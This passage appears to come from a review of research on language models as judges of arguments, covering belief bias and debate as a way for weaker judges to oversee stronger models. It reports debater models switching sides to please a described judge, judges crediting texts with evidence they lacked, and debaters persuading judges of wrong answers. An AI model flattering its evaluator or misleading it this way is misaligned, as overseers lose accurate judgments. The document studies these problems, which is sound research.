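The two best models agreed with each other far more than with people. Qwen2.5-72B's ranking under the plain prompt correlated at 0.82 with Llama-3.3-70B's. Noise in the crowdworkers' choices may explain part of this difference, since it lowers every model's agreement with people. But the two models may also favor the same writing styles, which would make either a poor check on the other.

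Llama-3.3-70B's judgments agreed with people's almost equally well on all three qualities, with rank correlations of 0.48 for logic, 0.49 for rhetoric and 0.46 for dialectic. Ocampo and colleagues infer that the three were about equally hard to assess. The model may instead have based all three judgments on one general impression of each argument, since the plain prompts for the three qualities differed by only one adverb. Testing this would require pairs of arguments in which people found one more logical and the other more persuasive. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might mistake confident phrasing for logical quality.

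They also describe the models' choices as stable, because no model gave three different answers in three runs for more than 7.75% of pairs. This standard is lenient, since Mistral-22B with labelled examples, the model with that figure, gave the same answer in all three runs for only 35% of pairs. Most of the other models were much steadier, including Llama-3.3-70B, which gave the same answer every time when it had the examples.

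### Assessing the parts of an argument

A judge can match people's scores for whole texts without following the reasoning. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) asked more specific questions about 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. For each argument, five professional annotators noted whether the speaker gave reasons, whether these were consistent and relevant, and whether they made the conclusion more likely, which is close to argument strength as defined here. They also scored each argument from −2 to 2 and named the winner of each debate. The annotators agreed more on the questions about arguments (average kappa 0.86) than on the winner (0.41), so a judge that disagrees with them about who won is not necessarily wrong.

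GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek R1 answered the same questions. GPT-4o did best, with a weighted kappa of about 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant. Phi-3.5 MoE scored 0.0 on three questions, including whether the reasons made the conclusion more likely. The models often reported that a speaker had given no reasons, or that a passage wasn't an argument, in cases where the annotators usually found reasons.

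de Wynter and Yuan also checked whether each judge's scores fitted its own choice of winner. For the annotators, the player whose arguments had the highest total score won 73% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for the models. The rate was 71% for Phi-3.5 MoE but only 37% for o3-mini and 35% for DeepSeek R1. Phi-3.5 MoE was therefore fairly consistent with itself while agreeing with the annotators no better than chance on several questions. Consistency alone is poor evidence that a judge understands the arguments.

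The models in the debates could be quite persuasive. When de Wynter and Yuan played audio versions to groups of listeners, 62% of those who didn't know that AI was involved said they had changed their position, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew. Debating a model directly had less effect. Of the people who argued with a GPT-4 Turbo system equipped with rules for formal debate, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% of those who argued with ChatGPT.

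de Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue persuasively without understanding what it is talking about. Their experiment gives only indirect support for this, because the debaters were ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, while the judges were four other models, chosen to avoid favouring their own text. No single model had to do both tasks. Some of the disagreement may also concern what counts as an argument, since each judge first had to pick out the arguments it would assess. The gap between o3-mini's scores and its winners is harder to excuse in this way, because both came from the same model reading the same debates.

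The models picked the second player as the winner 62% of the time on average. In the human-model debates, the second player was the AI, so the models may have preferred its arguments, its more polished writing or simply whichever speaker came second. These explanations can't be separated using these debates.

### Arguments written to be strong or weak

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a factorial design, because political scientists had deliberately varied argument strength in some of the material it used. The paper is mainly about motivated reasoning, which includes interpreting information to reach a conclusion one already wants. In one of the four studies the researchers repeated, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave people arguments for and against oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a proposed American immigration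 law. Each side's argument was either strong or weak, making four combinations, and participants rated both sides' arguments from 1 to 7.

Pate and colleagues tried to collect between 44 and 56 responses from each of ten models in every condition. They expected that a judge able to recognise strength would rate the supporting argument well above the opposing one when only the supporting one was strong. Only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 showed this pattern on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed it on the DREAM Act. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B showed it on neither topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mixtral 8x7B left too many ratings blank for a full comparison with people.

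Pate and colleagues conclude that the models can't accurately assess argument strength, but this result may partly reflect the arguments used. If the original study sorted them by how readers reacted, O'Keefe's objection to pretests applies here, and a "weak" argument may merely be one that people found less appealing. The arguments are also more than ten years old, and Pate and colleagues note that some models may have been trained on text about these policies. A model that has learned how a prediction turned out could reasonably rate it differently from a participant in 2013.

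The expected pattern is also a stricter test than the strength effect. Suppose a model favours the DREAM Act. To use invented numbers, it might rate the supporting argument at 6 and the opposing one at 3 when only the supporting argument is strong, and at 5 and 4 when only the opposing argument is strong. The model misses the pattern because it rates the supporting side higher both times. But it also rates each argument one point higher when that argument is strong, which is a strength effect on top of a prior belief. Researchers can calculate this effect directly from the four combinations.

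Other results don't depend on anyone's labels. In another of the repeated studies, on tax cuts and an education bill, the arguments stayed the same and only the information around them changed, such as which party supported the bill. Most of the models still varied considerably in how much higher they rated one side's arguments than the other's. Old or badly sorted arguments can't explain this variation.

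The models' opinions also followed their own ratings less closely than people's did. Pate and colleagues measured how consistently support for a policy rose across conditions as the argument for it was rated higher relative to the argument against it. In the study of drilling and the DREAM Act, Kendall's tau was 0.79 for people and between 0.38 and 0.77 for the models. In the tax and education study, it was 0.90 for people and 0.66 for the best model, o3-mini. The evidence of erratic ratings therefore counts against the models, but the failure to separate strong arguments from weak ones could still be due to either the models or the arguments. Analysts who didn't know the original labels could help settle this by testing the old arguments with the kind of critical questions that the Dutch study used on the exam arguments. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so any answer would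 apply mainly to models of that kind.

Even closer agreement with people would not have shown that the models were judging strength. Of the seven models that gave enough ratings, six correlated significantly with the human ratings on drilling and the DREAM Act, with taus from 0.38 to 0.52. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model to show the expected pattern on the DREAM Act. When the political scientists emphasised party conflict, people tended to favour arguments for their own party's position, so a judge that considered only strength would agree less with those people.

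### Responding to arguments without telling them apart

A judge may readily change its verdict in response to arguments and still be unable to tell good ones from bad. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 human and 13,600 language-model ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. The raters saw an answer alone, with a model-written argument for it, with one against it, or with both. On average, arguments for an answer raised its ratings and arguments against it lowered them, for both people and models.

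This shows that the raters responded to an argument's direction, which is different from its strength. Responsiveness is the change in score when a judge sees a supporting argument instead of none, while the strength effect is the difference in score between seeing a strong argument and seeing a weak one.

Suppose two judges rate an answer 3 when they see no argument. The first raises its rating to 4 after any supporting argument. The second raises it to 4.5 after a strong one and 3.5 after a weak one. With equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, both judges have an average responsiveness of 1, but the strength effect is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Comparing arguments for an answer with arguments against it can't distinguish these judges, but it can reveal a different weakness. If the answer's rating rises after an argument for it and falls after an argument against it, at least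 one argument has moved the rating away from the right value.

Whether a judge should be easy to persuade depends partly on the question. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study persuadability in law, where a judge should be open to both sides but shouldn't let the skill of the advocates decide the case. They chose fifteen appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one judge had dissented. Because they take a dissent as a sign that competent experts can disagree about the case, they can't count correct verdicts, as researchers can in debates with known answers.

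In their experiments, several advocate models write arguments of varying quality for each side, and a judge model reads the facts and some of these arguments, then decides the case. Changing the advocates while keeping the facts the same shows how much the verdict depends on the advocacy. Suppose, to invent numbers again, that a judge model sides with the appellant 70% of the time when the appellant has the more convincing advocate and 40% when the respondent does. This judge is clearly persuadable, but the 30-point swing isn't an error in itself, because both outcomes are legally defensible. A judge model that ignored both advocates would show no swing, but it wouldn't be any better at recognising strong arguments.

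The swing could come from better legal points or from a more effective style. Suttle and Lillis identify stronger and weaker advocates by how convincing they typically are, so a large swing alone would partly reflect how they picked the advocates. Petty and Cacioppo's pretests have a similar circularity. Suttle and Lillis therefore also test the arguments' legal content separately from their rhetorical form, and compare the judge models' preferences with human experts' assessments of the same arguments.

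Comparing American and Irish cases provides another check. Earlier research suggests that language models have more knowledge of American law than of Irish law, so a judge model that relied on its own knowledge should be harder to sway in the American cases. If it were easier to sway in those cases, that might be because it had enough legal knowledge to recognize the better arguments.

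## When the judge's prior beliefs outweigh the argument

A judge can correctly classify a text as giving no reasons and still score it highly because the conclusion matches the judge's prior beliefs. The factorial design described earlier rules this out by giving every text the same conclusion. To measure the influence of prior belief, researchers instead keep the support the same and change the conclusion.

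Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, did this with fifteen judge models. They built a dataset of 27,756 persuasive texts about 1,263 claims: 442 misinformation claims, 348 harmful claims (many of them stereotypes) and 473 matters of opinion. The texts take different sides and range from one-sentence assertions to well-crafted arguments. The judges rated how persuasive each text was from 1 to 7.

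### A one-word difference

The simplest test compares a bare assertion with its negation. The judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. It gave the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can" a 6 and praised "its reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence cites neither.

Neither version gives a reason, so $\Delta\text{strength}$ is zero in the model of verdicts set out above, and $\Delta\text{surface}$ is close to zero because the sentences differ by one word. Any gap between their scores would therefore come mainly from the judge's prior belief. A judge rating only how well each text makes its case should give both the same score.

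All fifteen models rated the negated versions of harmful and false claims higher on average, whichever prompt Zahraei and colleagues used. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had the largest gap. It was 3.4 points on misinformation, more than half the scale's range. On harmful claims under the first prompt, the gap averaged about 1.8 points across twelve listed models, from 0.78 for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. GPT-4o mini had a gap of 1.57. Most of these models are small, but DeepSeek V3.2, by far the largest open model among them, had one of the widest gaps at 2.51.

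Some judges also gave 6 or 7 to a bare assertion they agreed with and 1 or 2 to a well-crafted argument for the other side. This result is more striking but harder to interpret. An argument that bleach cures COVID-19 can be fluent and well organised, but its premises have to be false or misleading, so it is not strong in the sense used here. The result shows that belief can outweigh rhetorical skill. Showing that it outweighs argument strength would require well-supported arguments for conclusions the judge rejects, which are hard to find among false claims.

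### Four prompts and the reasons judges gave

Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed, and none removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. For the final version of Tulu 3, the gap on misinformation was between 2.97 and 3.42 points under all four.

The explicit instructions to set belief aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would widen it about half of the time by chance, so this figure is better evidence that the instructions were useless than that they did harm.

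Asking the judge to explain its reasoning had similar results in a set of follow-up tasks, enlarging the gap in 40% of conditions. In one of these conditions, where OLMo-3-7B judged debates about harmful claims, its preference for the true side rose from 0.36 points without written reasoning to 2.86 with it. The explanations referred to factual accuracy rather than to how the speeches were built, so writing them may have made the model focus more on whether the claim was true.

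The explanations also help show whether a judge overlooked a text's weakness, as the Dutch students seem to have done, or noticed it and gave it no weight. Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasoning that eight models wrote for bare assertions they had scored at least 5 out of 7. In 88% of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the lack of evidence. One judge gave a 6 to the statement that you cannot tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act. Its explanation acknowledged the lack of evidence but called the statement a "generally accepted truth".

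In another 11% of cases, the judge credited the text with vague scientific backing that it did not contain. In the remaining 1%, the judge named specific organisations or studies that the text did not cite. For example, one model praised the one-sentence claim that vaccines do not cause autism for citing the National Academy of Sciences.

The 88% is a share of the failures, so it doesn't show how often judges fail. It is also much easier to detect that a single sentence contains no evidence than that a school's grades might have risen for some other reason, and judges may well miss subtler flaws. A judge's written reasons also may not be what produced its score. Still, a prompt that only reminds a judge to look for evidence seems unlikely to help if the judge has already detected that there is none.

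### Essays and debate speeches

A judge rating the persuasiveness of a one-sentence assertion might rely on its own beliefs because it has nothing else to go on. Zahraei and colleagues therefore gave seven models longer texts to judge, based on 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In one task, the models graded well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. In another, they scored two debaters whose speeches shared a structure, and the researchers swapped the speaking order to check that it did not explain the results.

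The table gives the results on harmful claims for the four models with published figures on all three tasks. Each number is the advantage, in points, of the side the model was likely to agree with.

| Judge | Bare assertions | Well-written essays | Debate speeches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

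The four models have almost the same gap on bare assertions, but on essays Gemma-2-9B's gap is fourteen times as large as Llama-3.1-8B's. So a model that rates bare assertions by whether it agrees with them may still grade full essays fairly evenly, and a developer choosing a judge for essays would learn little from testing it on bare assertions.

Some of the gap in essay scores may be legitimate. An essay for a harmful stereotype can match its counterpart paragraph by paragraph and still rest on worse premises. Wachsmuth and colleagues define cogency as requiring acceptable premises, so a grader who marks such an essay down isn't necessarily reacting to its conclusion. The debate scores are similarly ambiguous, because a judge asked who is right should favour the true side when the speeches are otherwise equal.

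A third task shows why a judge isn't always wrong to side with its prior beliefs. Zahraei and colleagues gave models an authoritative-looking document that supported a claim the models had learned to reject, then counted how often they went against the document. On misinformation, Gemma-2-9B did so 90% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 89%, GPT-4o mini 39% and OLMo-3-7B 19%. This is a serious failure if the task is to report what the document supports, but if the task is to decide whether bleach cures COVID-19, a model that rejects a false document does better.

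### Are true claims simply more persuasive?

A similar objection applies to the whole experiment. "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" may really be more persuasive than the opposite claim, because nearly every reader will accept it. In the taxonomy of argument quality described earlier, effectiveness depends on the audience, and a judge that predicts what readers will accept may be rating persuasiveness in an ordinary sense.

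One reply is that most readers accepted the claim beforehand, so the sentence hasn't persuaded them of anything. Zahraei and colleagues report that the human raters, who seem to have taken this view, gave both sentences about bleach a 1. The raters presumably didn't think that bleach cures COVID-19, so people can agree with a claim without rating it as persuasive. But their ratings can't show that the models misjudged persuasiveness, since the raters and the models may have understood the scale differently. The results from the rhetoric-only prompt are stronger evidence, because that prompt excluded the generous reading and the gap remained.

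People can have this bias too, though. In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, Hedrih (2025) describes three experiments in which the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked participants to rate arguments about disputed political issues, such as whether abortion should be legal in the United States. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones used circular reasoning or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument's claim affected their ratings roughly three times as much as the argument's quality did. It made no difference whether they stated their own beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

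The third experiment included a test on people that closely resembled the one with "can" and "cannot". For each topic, Deans-Browne and Singmann used essentially the same mixed evidence in a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument, changing only the order of the sentences and the conclusion. Participants on the left and on the right preferred the version that matched their own politics.

These participants rated whole arguments, whereas the people who gave both bleach claims a 1 rated single sentences. A sympathetic reader can interpret several sentences of evidence to fit the conclusion, but can't do that with a bare assertion. If that explains the difference, the judge models are unusual in showing the bias even when there is nothing to interpret charitably. The factor of three cannot be applied to models, because it depends on how bad the bad arguments were and how strongly the participants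 felt.

Models and people can share a bias and still respond differently to arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares their responses to individual arguments and finds that the size of the difference depends on how an argument is written and which persuasion strategy it uses, but not on the type of claim under debate.

### An invented person

A better test of the objection uses claims that are neither true nor false outside the experiment. Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and wrote documents about his life. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 that criticised him, then asked each copy to rate how persuasive statements about him were.

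After the praise, the model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its ratings of strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is not smart" rose from 1 to 7, and its rating of the statement that he is compassionate fell from 7 to 1. Because the ratings moved in opposite directions, the training can't just have made the model more generous or more severe. The criticism also raised the ratings of statements both with and without the word "not", so negation alone doesn't explain the effect.

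These are some of the most dramatic examples. Zahraei and colleagues report average shifts of about 1.0 to 1.7 points for groups of similar statements. The examples also suggest that the model's ratings were unstable to begin with, and a rating that starts at 1 or 7 by accident has room to change a lot. Before training, the model gave a 1 to the bare claim that Anvik is smart and a 7 to the bare claim that he is compassionate, although it had no information about him and neither claim came with a reason.

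The averages are still large enough to show that training a model on one-sided documents can change its rating of a text's persuasiveness. The text stays the same and there is no truth about Anvik to discover, so the change must come from the training. This rules out the version of the objection that attributes true claims' scores to their wording.

Zahraei and colleagues say that the experiment entirely eliminates truth-tracking as an explanation, but its design cannot rule that explanation out. To the model, a thousand documents praising Anvik are evidence that he is admirable. A judge that rates claims as persuasive whenever it treats them as true would produce the same results, and with real claims it would usually favour true ones. Rating claims this way would still be a mistake when the prompt asks about rhetoric.

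The experiment may not even have measured belief. The researchers trained the model on the praising documents 40 times and the critical ones up to 500 times, which is enough for a model to memorise them. Statements that resembled the documents may have scored higher because they were familiar. Researchers could check this by training a model on documents that repeatedly mention a claim to deny it, such as a biography explaining that rumours of Anvik's crimes are false. If the model then rated "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" highly, familiarity would be the better explanation.

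The experiment also used a single small model. It shows that training can produce this kind of belief effect, but not how much of the 2.51-point gap in DeepSeek V3.2, for example, has the same cause.

### How the gap grows during training

Tulu 3's developers released versions of the model from several points in its training, so we can see when the gap appears. After pretraining on general text, the model went through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the gap between negated and original claims after each stage, averaged over the four prompts.

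| Training stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| Checkable rewards | 2.41 | 3.17 |

The gap grew by 28% on harmful claims and 33% on misinformation during DPO, then barely changed. Zahraei and colleagues reasonably call DPO the critical stage of amplification, but more than three quarters of the final gap already existed after supervised fine-tuning. Some of it may predate fine-tuning, since a model can learn from ordinary text that bleach does not cure COVID-19. The table doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so it can't be used to check this.

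They also conclude that the training data causes the gap, not the optimisation method, because the gap persists through all three stages. But each stage changed both the data and the method, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Training the same starting model on DPO's answer pairs with a different method would test this more directly.

### Questions without an agreed answer

On misinformation, a judge's belief is usually correct, so it is hard to say when relying on it becomes a mistake. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific questions and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o either answered the questions, judged answers for the two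 sides, or judged debates about the questions. In each role, the model could remain neutral by calling the question debatable, declaring a tie or giving both sides the same score.

All five models were less neutral when comparing two answers than when answering the question themselves. They took sides even on whether to watch sports on television or in person. Debates also reduced neutrality for most kinds of question. A model's balanced answer to a controversial question is therefore poor evidence that it will judge the two sides evenly.

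Radharapu and colleagues then changed which models did the debating and concluded that judges keep their initial stance whoever debates. They measured the percentage of ties, which stayed fairly stable for each judge, but this doesn't show that the judge kept choosing the same side. A judge that declares a tie in 20% of debates could favour "yes" in the other 80% with one set of debaters and "no" with another. Both sides of each debate also seem to have come from copies of the same model, so a stronger debater would have improved both cases. Even a judge that weighed only the arguments might then have given similar verdicts.

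Other results in the same paper suggest that judges do respond to the texts. When the models scored answers one at a time, they often gave both sides equal marks if both were well argued, and Radharapu and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests that reasoning and presentation mattered more than the side taken. GPT-4o gave very low scores to one-word answers such as "yes" or "agree". The scoring criteria included depth and helpfulness, which a one-word answer lacks, but the result still suggests that judges don't reward unsupported claims in general. The unsupported claims that scored high in Zahraei and colleagues' experiments were ones the models had learned to accept.

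### The debaters' beliefs and the judge's

Verdicts that record which side won are more useful here. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 145 moral and controversial questions before a single judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first asked each debater every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer.

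The judge heard each question several times with different debaters, and its verdicts agreed in 77.7% of cases in consultancy, 85.9% in debates where the speakers took turns, and 84.5% in debates where both wrote at once. If these figures are the share of verdicts that went to the side that won more often, a judge choosing at random would score about 64%, 61% and 58%, because random verdicts rarely split exactly in half. The judge was clearly more consistent than that, and Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial part.

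That is plausible, but one side of a moral question may also have better arguments, and a judge that weighed only the arguments would then keep choosing that side. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for its own answers before the debates would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers did not do so. The debaters also mattered. In the simultaneous debates, where each model argued both positions, o3 won more than 70% of the time, which it could not have done if the judge had always chosen the same side.

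All four debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs, since language models tend to learn from similar text. In that case, a debater arguing for its own view was often arguing for the judge's view too, and would have had an advantage even if its arguments were no better than its opponent's.

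GPT-5-chat, acting as a second judge, compared arguments that each debater had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It tended to prefer the arguments against the debater's belief, and rated them as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opposing case more. Yet debaters won more often when they argued for their own beliefs, which gives some reason to suspect that the debate judge's beliefs decided some of the verdicts.

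The result is also hard to reconcile with the persuasiveness ratings. If GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' beliefs and rewarded agreement, it should have preferred the arguments for those beliefs. Perhaps it was less biased than the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested, or perhaps belief affects judgments of clarity and relevance less than judgments of persuasiveness. The arguments against the debaters' beliefs may also have been so much better that they overcame the bias. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing for something one doesn't believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate text, as lying does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to language models. A simpler possible explanation is that the less popular side needs more defending. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates and GPT-5-chat compared the arguments, so some of the contradiction may come from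 differences between the two judges.

Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues also described the judge to a debater and let it choose which side to defend. They wrote each description to conflict with the debater's belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The description was false, as the actual judge had instructions to be objective. All four models often abandoned their own position for one the described judge would like, but rarely did so without a description. They had not been trained for these debates. When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, a judge that favours its own beliefs gives a model a further incentive to learn those beliefs and argue for them.

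## Whether better arguments lead to truer verdicts in debate

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure a judge's accuracy by counting how often it chooses that answer after reading both sides of a debate. In several experiments, accuracy rose as the debaters improved. But a debater that gets better at winning may also win more often when it argues for the wrong answer. Debate works as Irving and colleagues hoped only if improvement helps the debater with the right answer more than it helps the opponent.

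### Hidden stories and verified quotes

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of a model argued over three rounds, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could quote from the story. Software marked quotes that matched the text as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

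When GPT-4-Turbo models debated, judge models chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% when they saw only the question. A judge model that could read the story reached 92.5%. Human judges did better than the models, choosing correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the four judge models, ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B.

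To find out what happens when debaters improve, Khan and colleagues built twenty debaters from four language models. Some wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and submitted the one that GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, found most persuasive. The researchers then held a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater with rating $E_1$ should beat one with rating $E_2$ with probability

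$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale.

They also gave each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it defended the right answer ($E^C$) and one for debates in which it defended the wrong answer ($E^I$). When a model debates a copy of itself, the formula predicts a judge accuracy of $1/(1+10^{(E^I-E^C)/400})$. A 200-point advantage for the right answer gives 76%, whether the two ratings are low or high. So if better arguments raised both ratings equally, accuracy would stay the same, however strongly the judge responded to the arguments.

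Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer, and debates between copies of more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts. Arguments were selected only for their persuasiveness, without using the right answers, so what the judge found persuasive must have been related to what was true.

Selecting for more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where no one argues the other side. In consultancy, it helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

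The more persuasive debaters also used more verified quotes, so Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes mattered. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates in which the debaters could only quote, could only argue, or could do both. It was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, and the ranking was the same in consultancy. Letting debaters explain their quotes made the judge less accurate, apparently because free text helped the side arguing for the wrong answer.

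Evidence is part of an argument's strength, so a judge that follows a well-chosen quote is responding at least partly to strength. But a judge that simply preferred the side with more verified quotes might do nearly as well. The models weren't very discerning about quotes either, since they sometimes accepted unverified ones despite the instruction. One could test whether a judge understands the evidence or just counts quotes by replacing a debater's relevant quotes with genuine but irrelevant ones of the same length from the same story. Only a judge that understands the evidence should become less confident in that side.

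Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Without the quote check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Debaters trained to win

Even when a judge knows that a quote is genuine, the judge must decide what it proves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a transcript in which two debaters disagree about why a family is travelling through space. One says the family wants to colonise planets, and quotes a relative who looks forward to building a community and having many children. The other says the family is after money, and quotes the grandfather's remark about having made a hundred million dollars. Both quotes are in the story, but the judge still has to decide whether the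 grandfather's fortune has anything to do with the journey.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, which Arnesen and colleagues trained to win instead of selecting the best of several arguments. They used a version of direct preference optimisation, the method that appeared earlier as a stage in Tulu 3's training. Two speeches for the same side were compared by their reward $r$, the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training then pushed the model towards preferring speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

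$$\sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0)-\gamma\, r(y_1)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much a difference in confidence counts. If one speech would leave the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, an invented $\gamma$ of 10 gives a target of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. Nothing in the calculation depends on which side is right.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the right answer only half of the time. It was also overconfident. The results therefore apply to a judge trained for this task, which most judge models are not.

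Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. This difference makes it less likely that the debaters had simply learned to exploit the judge, since the consultants had the same opportunity.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads separate one-sided cases for both answers, written by consultants who never see each other's arguments. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Much of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from the judge comparing two cases, and less of it from refutation.

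However, accuracy rose with the speakers' skill in debate but not in double consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues think debate training encourages stronger arguments. That would explain the difference, but these consultants had trained for one-sided persuasion, so both the training and the format differed. Showing the judge the trained debaters' opening speeches without any replies would help separate the effects of training and format.

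### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A judge that can't read the story has to rely on the debaters, but in 2024 Kenton and colleagues also tested questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less capable. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the judge couldn't see the article. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with no information hidden from the judge, and one used images. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

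When judges could not see the article, they reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy or no help. The exception was Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than on its own. All the judges did best when they could read the article.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which had no extra ability to contribute but could still mislead it with arguments for wrong answers.

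More persuasive debaters also made less difference in Kenton and colleagues' experiments than in Khan and colleagues'. They improved the judge's accuracy when an article was hidden from it, but had much less effect when the judge could see everything. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on what debaters write when they can't get the information themselves. A judge that can attempt the question itself may largely follow its own answer.

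When consultants argued for the answer they would have chosen anyway, judges found them equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. In a debate, where an opponent defended the other answer, judges were much better at recognizing when the first debater had chosen wrongly, but slightly worse at recognizing when it had chosen correctly.

That isn't direct evidence that the judges ignored the strength of the consultants' arguments. When a capable model chooses a wrong answer, it probably does so because it has a plausible argument for it, like the $2^7$ argument in the letter problem. The judge may weigh that argument sensibly and still have no way to see what is missing from it, which an opponent can supply.

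### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Three hypothetical judges could each be right 90% of the time after a debate, but for different reasons. The first already knows the answer to 80% of the questions, ignores the debates and guesses the rest. The other two know none of the answers beforehand. The second picks the better-supported answer, and the third picks the side with more verified quotes, which happens to be the right side 90% of the time.

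Testing the judges without any arguments identifies the judge that ignores debates, because it still scores 90%. The other two both score 50%, so this test doesn't distinguish the judge that weighs support from the one that counts quotes. Distinguishing them requires transcripts altered to weaken the support while keeping the number of quotes the same.

Prior knowledge is a particular concern when the debate is about a well-known subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19, using reference sources as evidence. AI judges were right 69.8% of the time, and 78.5% of the time when prompted with the personas and beliefs of different kinds of people. Judges may have known some of these answers from training, so neither percentage alone measures what they learned from the debates. The 8.7-point difference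 is unlikely to come from the quality of the arguments, because giving the judge a persona doesn't make a debater's argument stronger.

Rahman and colleagues' experiment with people is easier to interpret, because each person judged a claim both before and after hearing from the models. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Although the net change in consultancies was small, consultants changed many verdicts in both directions. People who began with the wrong answer ended up right 74.7% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and people who began with the right answer ended up wrong 50.7% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

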